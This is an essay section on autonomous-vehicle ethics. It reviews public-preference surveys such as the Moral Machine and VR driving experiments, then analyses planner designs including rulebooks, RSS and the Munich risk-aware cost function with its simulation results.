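Gogoll and Müller's argument also considers only people who own cars. Pedestrians and cyclists have no setting to choose, and egoistic settings make them less safe without giving them any protection in return. This makes personal settings look even worse. But a mandatory setting that car owners choose in their own interest need not be fair to people on foot. The argument resembles the commission's vaccination argument and, like it, justifies a common rule only to people whose risk the rule reduces.

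A regulator could compromise between the two positions by allowing a knob without the egoistic end, or by making owners pay more for insurance the further they turn it that way. The commission's rule that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people would already exclude the most egoistic settings. However, the German act's accident-avoidance clause does not include that rule, and being inside the car is not obviously a personal characteristic. That clause might therefore allow a manufacturer to sell the knob in Germany today.

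Robotaxis change the question because their passengers don't own them. A passenger could in theory choose a setting in the app, but the company decides whether to offer that choice. Companies compete for passengers, so each has some reason to protect its customers at the expense of everyone else on the street, and none would want to be the first to stop. The prisoner's dilemma therefore applies to fleets at least as well as to private owners, and the case for a common rule is stronger for fleets. Kriebitz and colleagues want the state, not the companies, to decide whom a car may hit, and on this point their argument is the stronger one.

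## Surveys and driving experiments: what people want the car to do

In arguing for one mandatory setting, Gogoll and Müller assume that owners would otherwise choose settings that protect themselves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) tested something close to this assumption in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, using six online surveys. They recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents each.

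### Approving of a car and wanting to own it

In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians.

Participants were much less keen to own a self-sacrificing car. The third survey asked them to imagine riding with a relative. On average, they still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not, but their median likelihood of buying the car was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protects its passengers at all costs. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The median participant gave the self-sacrificing car 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but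 only 33 as one to buy. This preference for other people to have the self-sacrificing car is the pattern in Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma.

The people in these surveys mostly didn't want a common rule, although Gogoll and Müller expected even selfish owners to vote for one. Average agreement with a law forcing a car to sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians was about 40 out of 100. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a regulated one. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a mandatory rule might lead to more deaths overall, because it could delay a technology that prevents many more deaths than the rule does.

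That conclusion depends on crash dilemmas being rare, because if they were common, the rule itself would save many lives. But if they are rare, the rule adds little risk for buyers, and well-informed buyers would have little reason to refuse the car. They may still refuse because the thought of a car that might sacrifice them is vivid. The surveys also recorded intentions about a product nobody could buy in 2015, and the researchers warn that these attitudes may not last.

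People's choices also seem to depend on what they expect others to do. One of the 29 papers reviewed in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reports experiments in which participants decided whether their car should swerve into a wall to spare five pedestrians. They chose the wall more often when they believed other drivers did the same. In a strict prisoner's dilemma this belief should make no difference, because the selfish choice is better whatever the others do. Some people are apparently willing to accept a risk if they think everyone else will, and a common rule would give them that assurance.

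### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers had the idea for the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 and let anyone judge crash dilemmas. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report in *The Moral Machine experiment* that the site collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories.

Each session had 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car was about to kill somebody, and the visitor chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. The software generated one dilemma entirely at random. It drew the other twelve from about 26 million possibilities, with two for each of six contrasts: sex, age, physical fitness, social status, the number of lives, and humans against pets. The characters included doctors, executives, homeless people, criminals, babies and cats. The software also varied whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians,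 whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to save a group.

A visitor who saved two young women instead of one old man might have cared about age, sex or number, so a single answer doesn't show which factor mattered. The researchers used conjoint analysis to separate the effects of the nine factors. They compared how often visitors spared characters with a feature and how often they spared characters without it, averaging over everything else that varied. If visitors spared the young in 70% of cases and the old in 30%, for example, the effect of youth would be 40 percentage points.

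Visitors strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people who crossed legally over jaywalkers. They also favoured people of high social status. They only weakly preferred saving women, fit people and pedestrians, and keeping the car on course.

The researchers grouped 130 countries into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. Participants in the first cluster, which contains North America and much of Europe, leaned more towards letting the car stay on course. The preference for saving the young was weaker in the second, which contains many East Asian and Islamic countries. Participants in the third, made up of Latin America and some countries with French influence, more strongly favoured saving women, the young and the fit, and had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. Participants from poorer countries were more lenient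 towards jaywalkers, and those from countries with greater economic inequality more strongly favoured saving people of high status.

The participants chose to visit the website, so the sample includes only people with an internet connection and some interest in deciding who should die in a cartoon scenario. Collecting forty million answers reduces random error but doesn't correct for this self-selection, and the visitors may differ from the people who will share the road with the cars. Visitors could report their age, politics and religion only from October 2016, and doing so was optional.

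### Offering equal treatment

The website also gave visitors no way to answer that sex or age should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with about 2,350 Americans and Britons, selected to resemble their countries' populations in age, sex and ethnicity. They randomly gave each participant one of two versions of a questionnaire. In the first, participants had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or women to save men. The second added the option of treating the lives of both groups equally.

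People who had to choose whom to save answered much like visitors to the Moral Machine, and 87.7% of them saved women. Of the people who could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did.

These two figures show how a forced choice can create an apparent bias. Suppose that both groups held the same views, so that about 98% of each thought sex should not count. If those people had tossed a coin when forced to choose, about 51% of the group would have saved women. Instead almost 88% did, so most people who saw no good reason to choose either sex must have chosen women, perhaps out of old-fashioned courtesy. An engineer who looks only at the forced answers would see a strong preference for women and might write it into the cost function. The car would then discriminate against men, even though nearly all the people surveyed reject such discrimination.

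Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object to the wording. The first two options in the questionnaire mention killing, while the third mentions only treating lives equally, which sounds much nicer. They point out that it could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people." Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, where the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For half of the questions, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. It stayed high on sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% of people now wanted the car to spare those who obeyed the law.

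Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page that visitors could open after the 13 dilemmas. It had a slider for each factor, which visitors could put in the middle if they thought the factor should not count. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the middle was the most common position for sex, fitness, staying on course, pedestrians against passengers, and social status, although the same people's choices in the dilemmas had favoured the rich and successful. For age, the slider positions still leaned clearly towards saving the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment.

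Both methods have a flaw that could explain the gap on age. The website set each slider's starting position from its estimate of the visitor's preferences, based on their earlier choices, so someone who had saved children when forced to choose found the slider already set toward saving children. Bigman and Gray's first wording pushed answers in the other direction, so the share of people who want age to count is uncertain. The two teams' results agree fairly well on sex, fitness and status, and most people support the German ban on weighing lives by those features. The ban on using age may be less popular.

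Norbert Paulo, in a later paper with Bigman among his co-authors, argues that people can also understand "equal treatment" in different ways, and proposes the concept of impartiality instead. If a car must hit either a child or an eighty-year-old, a respondent who chooses equal treatment might want the car to toss a coin, stay in its lane whoever is there, or hit whichever of them is likelier to survive. The last rule doesn't mention age, but in practice it would usually spare the eighty-year-old if her bones are more fragile.

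### Risk in ordinary traffic

In all of these dilemmas, somebody is certain to die. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked about a situation much more like the narrow street, in which a car drives between two other road users and there may be no accident. They cite a Google patent for a car that moves away from a lorry on one side even if that brings it closer to a small car on the other, so the industry has considered this choice too.

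The survey covered 1,807 people in Germany, a sample representative by age, sex and federal state. Each participant saw one picture of a self-driving car between two other vehicles and could move it left or right in 99 small steps. A collision was very unlikely, but moving the car closer to one vehicle made hitting that vehicle more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The chance of a collision was lowest in the middle, so someone who only wanted to avoid crashes would have left the car there.

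Most participants moved the self-driving car out of the middle, towards the neighbouring vehicle with fewer people inside. When one neighbouring car had a single passenger, participants gave the other about two more steps of room for each extra passenger it carried. They did nearly the same when they had to imagine sitting in the self-driving car themselves, although leaving the middle raised their own risk of dying. In a follow-up with about 100 of them, 92% knew that the middle was the safest place for the passenger.

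Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about small risks than about certain death, and that the social dilemma may be milder in ordinary traffic. The first conclusion is plausible. The second is less certain, because they asked where the car *should* drive, not which car people would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants also gave unselfish answers about what a car should do, but became selfish when asked which car to buy. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating their experiment with real money at stake.

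The results for cyclists are a little worrying. With one person on each side, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room than the driver, though the difference could be due to chance. The more people the other car carried, the closer participants moved to the cyclist. Cyclists nearly always ride alone, so a planner that copied these answers would regularly take room from them and give it to full cars, much as a rule that minimises the number of victims works against people who walk alone. In the survey everyone died, whereas on a real street a minor collision could kill the cyclist and only dent the car. Participants might have answered differently if the survey had reflected this.

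### Turning choices into weights

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, built a formula from people's choices. This formula, called an ethical goal function, scores each possible action by how well it fits people's moral preferences. It works like a cost function, except that the car picks the action with the highest score instead of the lowest.

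The researchers recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, 78% of them students. Each participant read 24 written dilemmas and chose one of two actions or neither. The actions differed in six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, how responsible the victim was for the danger, the victim's age, whether the car broke the law, and harm to the environment.

To turn the answers into weights they used a multinomial logit model. The model gives every level of every attribute a weight, and an action's utility, $U$, is the sum of its weights. Leaving aside the option of choosing neither, which people seldom used, the probability that someone picks action A over action B is

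$$P(A) = \frac{e^{U_A}}{e^{U_A} + e^{U_B}}$$

If the utilities are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's utility rises further above B's. To fit the model, a program searches for the weights that make the participants' choices most probable. Suppose two actions differ only in that A severely injures someone and B kills them. If 76 out of 100 people choose A, the best estimate of the gap between the two weights is $\ln(76/24)$, or about 1.15. Gros and colleagues found this same gap, with a weight of 0.45 for a severe injury and −0.70 for a death.

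Suppose the car can either kill someone while obeying every traffic law or severely injure them by running a red light. The model gives full legality a weight of 0 and a severe violation a weight of −1.87. With everything else equal, the lawful killing has a utility of −0.70 and the unlawful injury −1.42, so the model expects about 67% of people to prefer the killing. A car that always chose the option with the higher utility would kill the person every time.

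The participants almost certainly did not want this. When the researchers asked which attributes a car should always consider, everyone named physical harm and only 13% named legality. The cause is probably statistical, because several attribute levels overlapped so much that the program could not reliably separate their effects. Gros and colleagues later removed some of these levels, and the simplified weights may work better. They also added a fixed rule that applies before the weights, so the function always prefers an action that causes at most a minor injury to one that causes a severe injury or death. But the rule puts severe injuries and deaths in the same class, so it would not help here.

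The simplified model correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices it had not been fitted to, compared with 50% for guessing. Disagreement between participants probably explains part of the shortfall. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Averaging such answers can produce a rule that nobody holds. For example, if half the participants think age should count heavily and half think it shouldn't count at all, the model will give age a moderate weight.

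Participants often said that favouring younger people was problematic, but they did it anyway. A German manufacturer whose cars used weights based on these choices in a crash would break the law.

Gros and colleagues see the function as a first draft and propose to revise it through a "socio-technological feedback loop". Designers turn public preferences into rules for the car, developers build and check the system, operators watch how it behaves on the road, and regulators set the legal and moral limits throughout. Each group shares what it learns with the others. Next, the researchers plan to show people simulated decisions and the reasons for them, and to change the weights if people object.

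Such a loop would probably catch the lawful killing, since anyone who saw it would complain. It would be worse at catching errors that suit the people giving feedback. If these are mostly passengers, they may rate a car highly even if it passes cyclists too closely. Much therefore depends on whom the designers ask and on whether regulators overrule them when necessary.

### Driving in virtual reality

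Some psychologists think written dilemmas are too abstract and that people should have to act. In an experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, Leon Sütfeld and colleagues put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car, with two obstacles ahead (objects, animals or people) and room to avoid only one. A model that gave each obstacle a single number for the value of its life predicted the choices well, though participants were less consistent when they had less time. Sütfeld and colleagues proposed using such models in real cars, arguing that a system's ethics "should be based on human decisions made in the same context".

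In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) used a similar set-up with 189 people. When one adult stood in one lane and two, four or six stood in the other, no more than 12 participants drove into the larger group. Participants spared children before adults and adults before old people. Most also drove onto a pavement and hit one person there to save a group on the road, whereas a car programmed to respect duties and rights would have stayed on the road. They chose the pavement most consistently when the group had at least three people.

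In the last part of the experiment, participants could save a group only by driving off a cliff, which is almost exactly the German commission's hillside case. About half were willing to do this for the smallest group, and most did when five or more people were in the road. But the experiment used virtual reality, so the danger wasn't real, and some participants said afterwards that they had stayed on the road because the car seemed too slow to kill anyone. Other experiments in Pucci and Gagliardi's review gave very different results. In one with 40 people, participants who faced certain death refused to kill others in slightly more than half of the scenarios. In another, with 15 people, nobody sacrificed themselves.

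In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, a commentary on Sütfeld's paper, Keeling (2017) objects to using such results in real cars. Sütfeld and colleagues had argued that because people's moral intuitions change with the context, there is no truth behind them that holds in every context. Keeling replies that this does not follow, since intuitions could vary while a single set of principles still determined what was right, just as guesses about a distance vary while the distance stays the same.

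Keeling also objects that how people behave in a crash does not tell us how a car ought to behave. Someone could add the premise that human snap decisions are the right standard, but he finds this hard to believe. Drivers decide badly under pressure, through no fault of their own, whereas the engineers who program a car have months to think. He would rather the engineers started from one of the best moral theories.

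An experiment in Pucci and Gagliardi's review supports him on snap decisions. Thirty-two drivers in a simulator had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When they had to hit either five pedestrians or one, 43% hit the one. When the other side was empty, only 62.5% avoided the five. The rest presumably failed to react in time, and a system that learned from these drivers would treat their slowness as a moral preference.

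### Judging the driver

According to the agent-deed-consequence model, a moral judgment combines assessments of a person's character, the act and its outcome. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) tested the model with everyday traffic scenes. In one, a parent is hurrying to get a child to school when the light turns yellow. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or speeds up. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision.

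In the first study, 457 ethicists read such stories or watched them as short videos. In the second, 146 students watched them on a 360-degree screen. Everyone rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points higher the ratings were for a good character than for a bad one, for obeying a rule than for breaking it, and for avoiding a collision than for having one. The students gave separate ratings for their personal view and for what was acceptable to society, and the table shows the personal ones.

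| | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, 360-degree screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | 1.06 | 3.72 | 3.27 |
| Obeying the rule | −1.37 | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| No collision | 1.97 | 0.13 | 0.73 |

Character was the only factor that clearly raised the rating in every column. The ethicists who read the stories cared more about the outcome and, oddly, preferred drivers who broke the rule. Cecchini and colleagues have no firm explanation but suggest that readers may have seen the violations as trivial. Those who watched the same events on video preferred drivers who kept the rule and hardly cared about the collision. By contrast, Pucci and Gagliardi report that switching between text and virtual reality made little difference in an experiment on life-and-death driving dilemmas. So, at least for minor incidents, a team basing a car's rules on public judgment could get opposite answers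 about obeying traffic law depending on whether it used text or video.

Some of the ethicists favoured virtue, others duties or good outcomes, but Cecchini and colleagues found no sign that these preferences affected how the ethicists weighed the three factors. Ethical theories gave four different answers in the case of the fallen cyclist, but they may matter less for decisions at a yellow light.

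It is unclear how a carmaker should apply the finding about character. The studies were about human drivers, and the bad ones were shown abusing a child or an animal, which would affect anyone's opinion of their driving. A car has no behaviour outside driving for people to judge. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that gentle braking and courtesy at junctions could serve as a substitute. This would make the car more pleasant to encounter, but people might also forgive it for taking risks they would condemn in a less polite car. A regulator who relied on public approval might then overlook a fleet that yields courteously to pedestrians but detects cyclists late.

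### What the experts think

Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, interviewed 46 experts, mostly from Western countries, of whom 33 had worked directly on developing self-driving cars. The interviewers described two crash dilemmas, then changed the details to see whether the experts would change their minds. In the second dilemma, a boulder falls in front of the car. If the car stays on course, its occupant dies in the crash, and if it leaves the road to avoid the rock, someone walking on the pavement dies instead.

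Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives, though not always for moral reasons. One argued that a car should steer towards a single person instead of a group because it can predict one person's movements better. Ten thought it most important to obey the rules of the road. Ten, some of them the same people, cared about who was responsible for the danger. Eight refused to let the car hit the pedestrian, however many occupants that would save, because the occupants had chosen to travel by car and the pedestrian hadn't. The German commission protects uninvolved people for the same reason. Five experts would consider whether the victims were good people, and three would always protect the occupants.

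These counts cannot show which principle the experts would rank highest, because the interviewers asked different follow-up questions depending on the answers. Still, the people who build and regulate the cars seem to disagree about as much as everyone else, so leaving the decision to experts would not end the disagreement.

Milford and colleagues also list six experts whose answers they considered evasive. One of the six had said that the car has more than two options and should distribute risk according to several principles, which is very close to what the European Commission's expert group recommends. The interviewers had asked for a choice between two deaths and did not count answers that rejected the choice. The Moral Machine similarly had no option for people who wanted equal treatment.

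### From what people prefer to what a car should do

Even a perfect survey would not close the gap Keeling describes between "is" and "ought". A rule that 90% of people want may still be unjust, so someone who wants to put it in a car needs a further argument.

Krügel and Uhl justify basing a car's decisions on people's judgments by drawing on contract theories of ethics, which hold that imposing a risk on people is acceptable if they have agreed to it. A car that learns from the judgments of a representative sample could count as carrying out such an agreement. They add that people give these judgments calmly, before they know which situation they will be in. A human driver who believes in leaving cyclists plenty of room may still squeeze past one when he is late, but a car can apply his principle even then.

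This is a good answer to Keeling's complaint about snap decisions, but it does less to show that the people at risk have agreed. In a vote on how much room to leave, people in full cars could outvote the cyclists, who would then bear most of the risk. The German commission faced the same difficulty with its vaccination argument and required that the programming lower everyone's risk. Researchers can also ask people to choose a rule without knowing who they will be on the road. But most surveys don't, and a representative sample of a country where most adults drive will contain mostly drivers.

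Awad and colleagues give a more practical reason for consulting the public. They want to know in advance which deaths would outrage people and turn them against self-driving cars. That gives a government reason to find out what people think, and perhaps to explain its rules better, but not always to do what they want. For example, Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, found in two experiments with about 250 people each that participants preferred to have a human driver rather than an AI decide in a crash dilemma, which is impossible in a car without a driver.

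Keeling's alternative is to start from the best moral theory, but philosophers don't agree on which theory is best. Somebody has to choose, and the people whom the cars will endanger have a better claim to take part than a company does, so public preferences are hard to avoid entirely. They are most dangerous when they decide whose life counts for more, because the majority's prejudices can then end up in the car or in the preference data used to train it. The law can forbid cars to weigh lives this way, as German law does for personal features.

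Preferences are more useful for questions that the law leaves open and that affect everyone in turn, such as how long a passenger should wait behind a cyclist before the car overtakes. These studies provide little evidence on this. Gros and colleagues considered delay as an attribute but left it out of their final six, and Krügel and Uhl's participants could move the car sideways but could not slow it down.

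## Simulation tests of planners with written moral rules

Engineers who write a moral rule into a planner, as a constraint or a term in the cost function, have to be more exact than lawmakers and philosophers usually are, because the planner must apply the rule to every trajectory it evaluates. Simulations can then show how the rule affects people on the road, and the results sometimes surprise its designers.

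### Ranking the rules

In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed one kind of constraint, the rulebook, which is a set of rules ranked by priority. Each trajectory gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule, with 0 meaning it doesn't break the rule at all. The car compares two trajectories on the highest-priority rule first and uses a lower one only if they tie.

Suppose a planner follows three rules in strict order of priority: avoid collisions, leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres, and keep moving. The car has room to pass a cyclist with only 1.49 metres to spare. Passing would break the second rule by a centimetre, while waiting breaks only the third, so the car waits. It would wait for an hour if necessary, because no delay can outweigh even a small violation of a higher rule. Designers can soften this by ignoring small violations or by combining the two rules into a weighted sum,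 but then they have to choose a tolerance or a weight, which the ranking was meant to avoid.

Rulebooks also let designers leave two rules unranked. A government could fix the order of the most important rules and let cities or manufacturers rank the rest. Until they do, the rulebook can't resolve conflicts between the unranked rules. For example, if the rules for keeping clear of the cyclist and of the oncoming car are unranked, and one trajectory leaves more room for the cyclist while another leaves more room for the car, neither is better overall.

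Adding more rules has limited benefit. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, considers a car that literally follows the novelist Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being. The car could not brake hard, even to avoid a crash, because hard braking can give its passengers whiplash. Engineers could write an exception for whiplash, but Goodall thinks they would never finish adding exceptions, because cars will keep encountering new road designs and freak accidents.

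Goodall also describes a bus that swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge and crash severely, hit the bus head-on and crash moderately, or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past avoids a crash if the bus swerves back and leads to a severe one if it doesn't, so ranking the outcomes isn't enough to choose without knowing how likely the bus is to swerve back. If a severe crash counts as 0.9 and a moderate one as 0.5, squeezing past is the better choice only when that chance is above about 44%. Later "risk-aware" rulebooks add such probabilities. Goodall's formula already includes them, and he considers judging the severity of each outcome the hardest part morally.

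### Never being to blame

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, has a narrower aim. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the Israeli company Mobileye proposed it in 2017 as a set of rules under which a car never causes a crash through its own fault. Its best-known rule sets the distance to the vehicle in front:

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

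Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front vehicle brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it reacts and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$. If the rear car keeps at least this distance, it will stop in time.

If both cars travel at 50 km/h, the reaction time is half a second, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 23 metres. Raising $b_{\min}$ to 6 m/s² reduces it to about 14 metres. The mathematics is equally sound in both cases, but someone has to decide which braking to assume, and that decision trades safety against the number of cars a road can carry.

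RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and places with poor visibility. If everyone followed them under the assumed conditions, nobody would crash. When someone else breaks them, the car must avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another. It may not be able to in the case of the fallen cyclist, and RSS gives no guidance on whom to protect there. RSS also doesn't rank safe trajectories, so once the car has left a cyclist the required space, any further space is optional.

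Focusing on fault also carries a risk. On the bridge, the car is equally blameless whether it hits the bus head-on or tries to squeeze past, although one may be much worse for its passengers. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) cites early research suggesting that planners that rely on responsibility alone could prioritize avoiding blame over preventing crashes.

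### The Munich planner, step by step

Geisslinger's dissertation gives a fuller account of the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built in Munich, which penalizes risk to everyone. The planner starts from a reference path along the lane and generates smooth two-second trajectories by combining several sideways shifts from it with several final speeds. Geisslinger found that planning further ahead took more computing time and brought no significant improvement. But a car at 100 km/h needs more than two seconds to stop. The planner can divide up the risk in a dangerous situation, but it may react too late to avoid the situation, and avoiding such situations was the German commission's top priority.

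For each trajectory, the planner then estimates the risk to each person. A neural network predicts the position of other road users at every tenth of a second, as a probability distribution centered on the most likely position. The collision probability is roughly the share of this distribution that the car's outline would cover. The calculation ignores sensor errors, so it underestimates the uncertainty about a cyclist whose position was measured wrongly.

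The other part of the risk is harm, which the model rates from 0 to 1 as the probability of a serious injury or worse. It estimates this separately for people inside vehicles and for people without protection. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so the planner gives the same harm value to a crash that badly breaks a cyclist's leg and one that kills her if both are certain to cause at least a serious injury. Each person's risk varies along the trajectory, and the planner keeps the highest value.

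The planner then applies the constraint by sorting the trajectories into four groups: those that are physically impossible, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and those that are valid. It chooses only from the best available group. If no trajectory is valid, the planner ignores comfort and delay and considers only risk. This changes the car's priorities abruptly, but in favor of safety.

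Finally, the planner compares the remaining trajectories by cost. In the dissertation's corrected version, the risk part of the cost is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R$$

where $n$ is the number of road users and the weights $w$ set how much each principle counts. The four terms are:

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i, \quad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|, \quad J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}, \quad J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$$

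The Bayes term, $J_B$, is the average risk, so it favours the least total harm. The equality term, $J_E$, is the average difference in risk between two people. The maximin term, $J_M$, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and is based on Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The exponent $\gamma$ reduces $J_M$ because harms are usually much larger numbers than risks.

Because the planner divides the Bayes term by the number of road users, it will accept more risk to a particular cyclist on a crowded street to save time, up to the maximum acceptable risk. An extra risk of 0.01 to one cyclist adds 0.005 to the term when the cyclist and the car are the only road users, but 0.0005 when there are 20. The passenger's lost time counts the same in both cases.

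The responsibility term, $J_R$, gives less weight to people who create danger. Each person's responsibility value, $r_i$, runs from 0 to just under 1. The planner calculates the area that each person could reach without breaking a traffic rule, and someone who would collide outside that area bears some responsibility. Drivers of motor vehicles always get a small value because their vehicles are heavy and fast. The planner thus gives jaywalkers less weight, which settles a question that Kriebitz and colleagues wanted the state to answer. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

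The preprint's formula needs two corrections. Its last term, for responsibility, has $J_B$ where the text means $J_R$, which cancels the Bayes term completely. That term also needs to be divided by $n$, as it is in the dissertation. Without the division, with two road users and an $r_i$ of 0.6, a cyclist's risk would count as 0.5 in the Bayes term and −0.6 in the responsibility term, so the two terms together would reward the car for endangering her. Dividing by $n$ means that her risk can lose weight but never count in favour of a trajectory.

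### Choosing between two trajectories

An invented example makes the conflict between the terms visible. The risks are far higher than in normal driving, to keep the numbers readable.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the ego vehicle | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Average risk (Bayes) | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| Difference in risk (equality) | 0.040 | 0.010 |
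| Greatest possible harm (maximin) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A does better on the Bayes term and B does better on the equality term. When the two terms have equal weight, B wins by 0.045 to 0.070, and it still wins whenever the equality weight is more than a sixth of the Bayes weight. But only a third of the gain in equality comes from making the cyclist safer. The rest comes from making the passenger less safe, so the levelling-down objection applies again.

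The maximin term also favours B, by 0.2 if the exponent is 1. That is nearly seven times the difference in the equality term and 40 times the difference in the Bayes term. If the greatest harms of A and B were swapped, the planner would choose A regardless of the equality term. In real driving, the maximin term outweighs the equality and Bayes terms even more, because risks are usually far smaller than those in the table while possible harms are not.

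A larger exponent brings the terms closer together. With an exponent of 20, the difference between harms of 0.8 and 0.6 falls to about 0.01, and the difference between harms of 0.4 and 0.2 almost vanishes, so the term responds only to the worst crashes. The exponent therefore determines which injuries count under the principle.

Geisslinger shows that each principle can give absurd results by itself. A planner using only equality would choose certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of a slight injury to one of them, because the first option harms both equally. A planner using only maximin would choose certain injuries with harm values of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of maximal harm to both people. That choice is defensible, but the planner would make it even if the chance of maximal harm were one in a million.

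### Two thousand scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations in cities, on country roads and on motorways. Some are recordings of real traffic, and others were invented to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a selfish planner, which considers only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner with no risk term. They left out responsibility and, as an example, gave the other principles equal weight.

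Among the 100 highest risks that each planner produced, the risks to vulnerable road users were clearly lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the risks to the ego vehicle were about the same. Cyclists and pedestrians still faced more risk than people in cars, because a collision hurts them more.

For his dissertation, Geisslinger replaced the equal weights with weights from an online survey. Each of its nine questions offered two ways of distributing risk between two people. In one question, the first option gives one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other safe. The second option gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of the greatest harm. The average risk is the same, so the answer shows whether someone cares more about equality or about avoiding the worst harm. The 247 participants with usable answers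 were mostly young men and mostly German. Their answers gave average weights of 0.53 for Bayes, 0.35 for maximin and 0.12 for equality. With these weights, the car in the example above would still narrowly choose B on the Bayes and equality terms.

The survey is less informative about the planner than it seems. Participants saw unadjusted harm values, but the planner reduces them with an exponent, so a maximin weight of 0.35 may not mean the same thing in both. People may also feel differently about a 20% chance of disaster than about a 0.002% chance.

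The next table gives the total harm from all simulated collisions with each planner. One unit is the greatest possible harm to one road user. Geisslinger includes vulnerable road users in the total for all other road users, so the column for other vehicles is that total minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Ego vehicle | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
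| No risk term | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users and increased the harm to people in the ego vehicle by about 6%. Harm to people in other vehicles also rose. Total harm hardly changed, so the planner mostly shifted harm from unprotected people to people in cars rather than making the road safer overall. Many would call that shift fair, and the European expert group asked for something like it.

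The Bayes principle alone did nearly as well as all three principles combined for vulnerable road users, and slightly better overall, so in this test the other two principles added very little to minimising total risk. The maximin planner, whose rule is meant to protect the worst-off, did more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner and was almost as bad overall as a planner with no risk term. Because it ignores probability, it can steer away from a terrible but very unlikely crash and into a likelier one.

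These totals come from few serious collisions, so one or two crashes could reverse the smaller differences. The gap between the combined and Bayes planners for vulnerable road users is only 0.08, less than a single bad injury would add. The scenarios are also unusually hard. In a 2023 competition on CommonRoad, the winning planners solved between 36% and 50% of them. The results therefore can't be used to estimate crash rates on real streets.

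Geisslinger found that the ethical and selfish trajectories differed only slightly in most scenarios and that the effect emerged over many scenarios. An inspector who watched a few drives would probably miss the effect.

### When the other cars don't react

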